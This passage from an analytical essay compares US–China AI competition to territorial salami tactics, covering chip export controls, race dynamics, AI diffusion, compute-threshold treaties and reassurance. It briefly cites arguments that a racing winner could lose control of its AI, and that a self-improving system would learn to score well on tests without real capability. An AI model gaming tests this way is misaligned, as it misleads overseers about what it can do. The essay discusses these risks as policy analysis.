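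Comparisons of individual models may also miss the main effect of chip export controls. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power could keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model, and recursive self-improvement would need thousands of copies.

Beijing regards the controls as a misuse of national security arguments to hold back China's development, and sees Washington as the one taking slices. American officials tend to present each new rule as closing a loophole, such as Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, but together the rules broadly limit a whole industry. The complaint resembles China's objection to Indian roads near the Line of Actual Control, because in both cases a state can shift the balance by what it does with its own property.

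The US rules on chip exports fit much of Maass's definition of salami tactics, because Washington imposes them without China's consent and keeps each below the level likely to provoke major retaliation. But not every change has tightened them. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let sales resume.

China has also shown that it can answer a small step. In September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. The next month Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By mid-November both governments had suspended these measures for a year. Beijing could respond without having to prove that the American rule threatened its survival, because its controls stopped short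 of force.

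## Where the comparison between territory and AI fails

A country that trains a better AI model takes nothing away from its rivals, and they may even benefit. If an American model designs a cancer drug, for example, China may be better off. By contrast, when China occupied Mischief Reef, the Philippines lost the use of it. Maass's model uses a single quantity, i, for both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, but in AI the two need not be equal.

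A rival can still lose security, because security depends on relative strength. Suppose two countries each have a military strength of 100, and AI raises one country's strength to 200. The other still has 100, but its share of their combined strength falls from half to a third.

The country that falls behind can also build its own model, whereas two countries cannot both hold the same reef. Building a model is less provocative than retaliating, but rushing to build it is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race leaves less time for safety research, so even the winner might lose control of what it had built. Claimants in the Spratlys did not face this risk when they built islands quickly.

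They describe the choice as a game in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, a country does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on the extra benefits they expect from cooperation and on their argument that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

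### Leads that leak

A garrison can keep other countries off a reef, but much of a lead in AI consists of knowledge, which spreads. Researchers publish methods, companies release models for anyone to download, and rivals can copy a model's answers or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels and put AI companies at the second or third, while only the highest protects against a determined attack by a powerful state. They also think a decisive advantage might require a very large lead, such as AI at level 30 when a rival's is at level 15. A rival that could steal each new model would probably not fall that far behind.

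However, thieves get only the model that exists on the day of the theft, and they need chips and skilled people to run and improve it. The leader can also keep its best models to itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of AI firms that agree to slow down, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting. The leader's actual lead could therefore grow even while the gap between released models shrinks.

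### Lawful work by private companies

International law forbids states to seize each other's land by force, so even a small seizure gives the victim a legal complaint. Training an AI model is ordinary commerce and gives rivals no such complaint. This difference matters less than it might seem, because China kept the artificial islands it built in the South China Sea despite the law, and Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment even though selling it had been legal. But Britain was regulating its own networks, and no government can regulate research in another country without that country's consent.

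Companies also take most of the steps in AI, often to win customers and without a national plan. A lead that grew this way would not be the result of salami tactics, just as Huawei's sales were not. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government is consistently racing. China has not clearly spoken or acted in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

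Rivals may not believe there is no plan. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government can buy what companies develop and may become more closely involved with them. They also cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although the laboratory is based in London.

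### When the last step matters most

In the earlier example of ten equal slices, resistance stopped being worthwhile after the fourth because too little was left to save. With AI, resistance could remain worthwhile for longer. Suppose the total is still 20, and resisting still costs 4 and has a 0.3 chance of success, but the first nine steps are worth only 0.5 each. The tenth, in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly, is worth 15.5. After nine steps, resisting would still save an expected 4.65, which is more than it costs.

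Waiting therefore does less harm than it does with territory, provided the defender can still act at the end. But if the leader had used its AI to protect itself, cutting the defender's chance of success to 0.25, resisting would save only about 3.9. The defender would then have waited too long, even though most of the loss was still to come.

The tenth step might also be hard to recognise. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all of the work on new AI systems to AI doing all of it. On that definition, the process has no obvious starting point.

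In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that a sudden last step would happen. He argues that an AI system improving itself in isolation would learn to score well on tests without becoming equally capable elsewhere. To excel in other fields, AI would need to be used in the real world, which takes time. If he is right, rivals would also have more warning, because widely used products are harder to hide than laboratory experiments.

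### The parts that resemble land

Chips, data centres and power stations are much more like territory than algorithms are. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, while any number of laboratories can use the same algorithm. Data centres and power stations also take much longer to build than a file takes to copy. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between nations, counts cheap, plentiful electricity and access to chip factories among a country's natural advantages.

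Competition over chips is partly competition over territory, because a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. But a lead in chips has to be constantly renewed because chips become outdated within a few years, while a runway on Mischief Reef keeps its value even when someone builds a better one elsewhere.

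Dependence on a supplier can grow as it did with Huawei. If a country's ministries and armed forces build their software around one company's models, they may have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch suppliers. Technical standards can have a similar effect, because companies that did not write them have to adapt their products. Models that customers can download and run themselves weaken this dependence. The US Defense Department has also spread its business across several suppliers. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A small ally without AI companies of its own has fewer choices.

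### Two views of how long a lead would last

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think a lead in AI would compound. In their view, AI that could do most human work would speed up research and economic growth, and the country that controlled it would turn its wealth and technology into military superiority. Patell and Guest accept that a small initial lead might compound, but stress that it may never become decisive. The leader would still have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly treats keeping a lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties.

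The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect much slower effects. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and *diffusion*, the gradual spread of those products through society. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a country gains little from having models that are six months ahead, because it will need years to make full use of either the newer models or the older ones.

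The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, a serious limitation here. A small team of specialists can use AI to break into a rival's networks even if their own country's hospitals and law firms have not adopted it. Other kinds of military power would take longer to change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which factories still have to produce.

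Figures from 2026 show fast adoption by individuals but more limited use by firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026, though only a quarter of those users did so daily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found, using a US Census Bureau survey, that 18 per cent of American firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57 per cent used it in three business functions or fewer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the figure for organisations much higher, at 88 per cent, presumably because it covers a different group. It also finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across whole economies.

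AI adoption may take less time than historical examples suggest. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American homes, but Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows that newer technologies have generally spread faster.

The 2026 evidence on the models themselves does not yet show a self-reinforcing lead. Stanford HAI describes the best models as nearly indistinguishable, and the gap between American and Chinese models is still a matter of months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result could soon be out of date, since coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

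The two views are closer than they first appear. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if he is right about jobs, a rival's armed forces might have reason to worry much earlier.

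### Nothing to stand in front of

At Doklam, Indian soldiers stopped China from building a road by standing in its path. An AI project takes place inside a country's own borders, where foreign soldiers could not block it without invading. Chip controls are the nearest equivalent to blocking, because they withhold something the project needs, but they do not force the rival to choose between stopping and fighting.

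Tripwires fail for a similar reason. A company can train a model without attacking anyone. Foreign inspectors in a data centre could partly replace a tripwire, since expelling them would be a clear warning. But expelling inspectors is much less serious than killing soldiers, and it would not draw the inspectors' government into a fight.

Several other methods apply to AI more easily. A government can impose trade penalties from a distance, as China did with rare earths. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not the algorithms inside it.

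### Agreed limits and inspections

China and India restricted what their patrols could do without settling where the border ran. Governments could similarly agree to limit certain AI activities without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft of such a treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and its main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model.

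| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce these rules because the most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make.

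A numerical limit is much clearer than a ban on "recursion", but developers could still make progress while staying under it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit a similar project. But if algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a developer could match R1 within the limit after two years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips less useful.

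Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for a treaty. Barnett and Scher suggest first preparing an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments halt AI development together if they later decided to. Governments would have to commit to less at the start, though they would still have to let others monitor their chips.

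### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest propose that if the United States gained an overwhelming lead in AI, it should adopt a strategy of *restraint*, in which it would convince other countries that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival. But an attacker also benefits from calming fears of further losses, as Xi's 2015 remark about the Spratlys did, so a rival would have good reason to distrust assurances alone.

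A promise is more convincing if a government that meant to break it would be unwilling to make it. Most ordinary signals fail this test. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would also spend money to gain time to secure its lead. Fear of a bad reputation might not restrain a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had such power, or lose office to a more aggressive one.

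The United States could instead offer collateral that it would lose if it attacked. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of its AI chips in a foreign country and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a loss that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and the United States might take the chips back by force.

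Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, but they cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check that the systems it knew about complied and that no secret ones existed, so this approach needs much the same inspections as a treaty.

Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example of the data centre, sabotage was worthwhile only if the rival saw more than about a 20 per cent chance of falling permanently under the leader's power. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that such dominance is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined chance is 28 per cent, so the rival attacks. If reassurance cuts the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the combined chance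 falls to about 17 per cent and the rival does not attack.

More modest measures might be enough for that. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, a stronger role for Congress in decisions to strike first, and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. But they warn that new rules for such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expects to have them soon.
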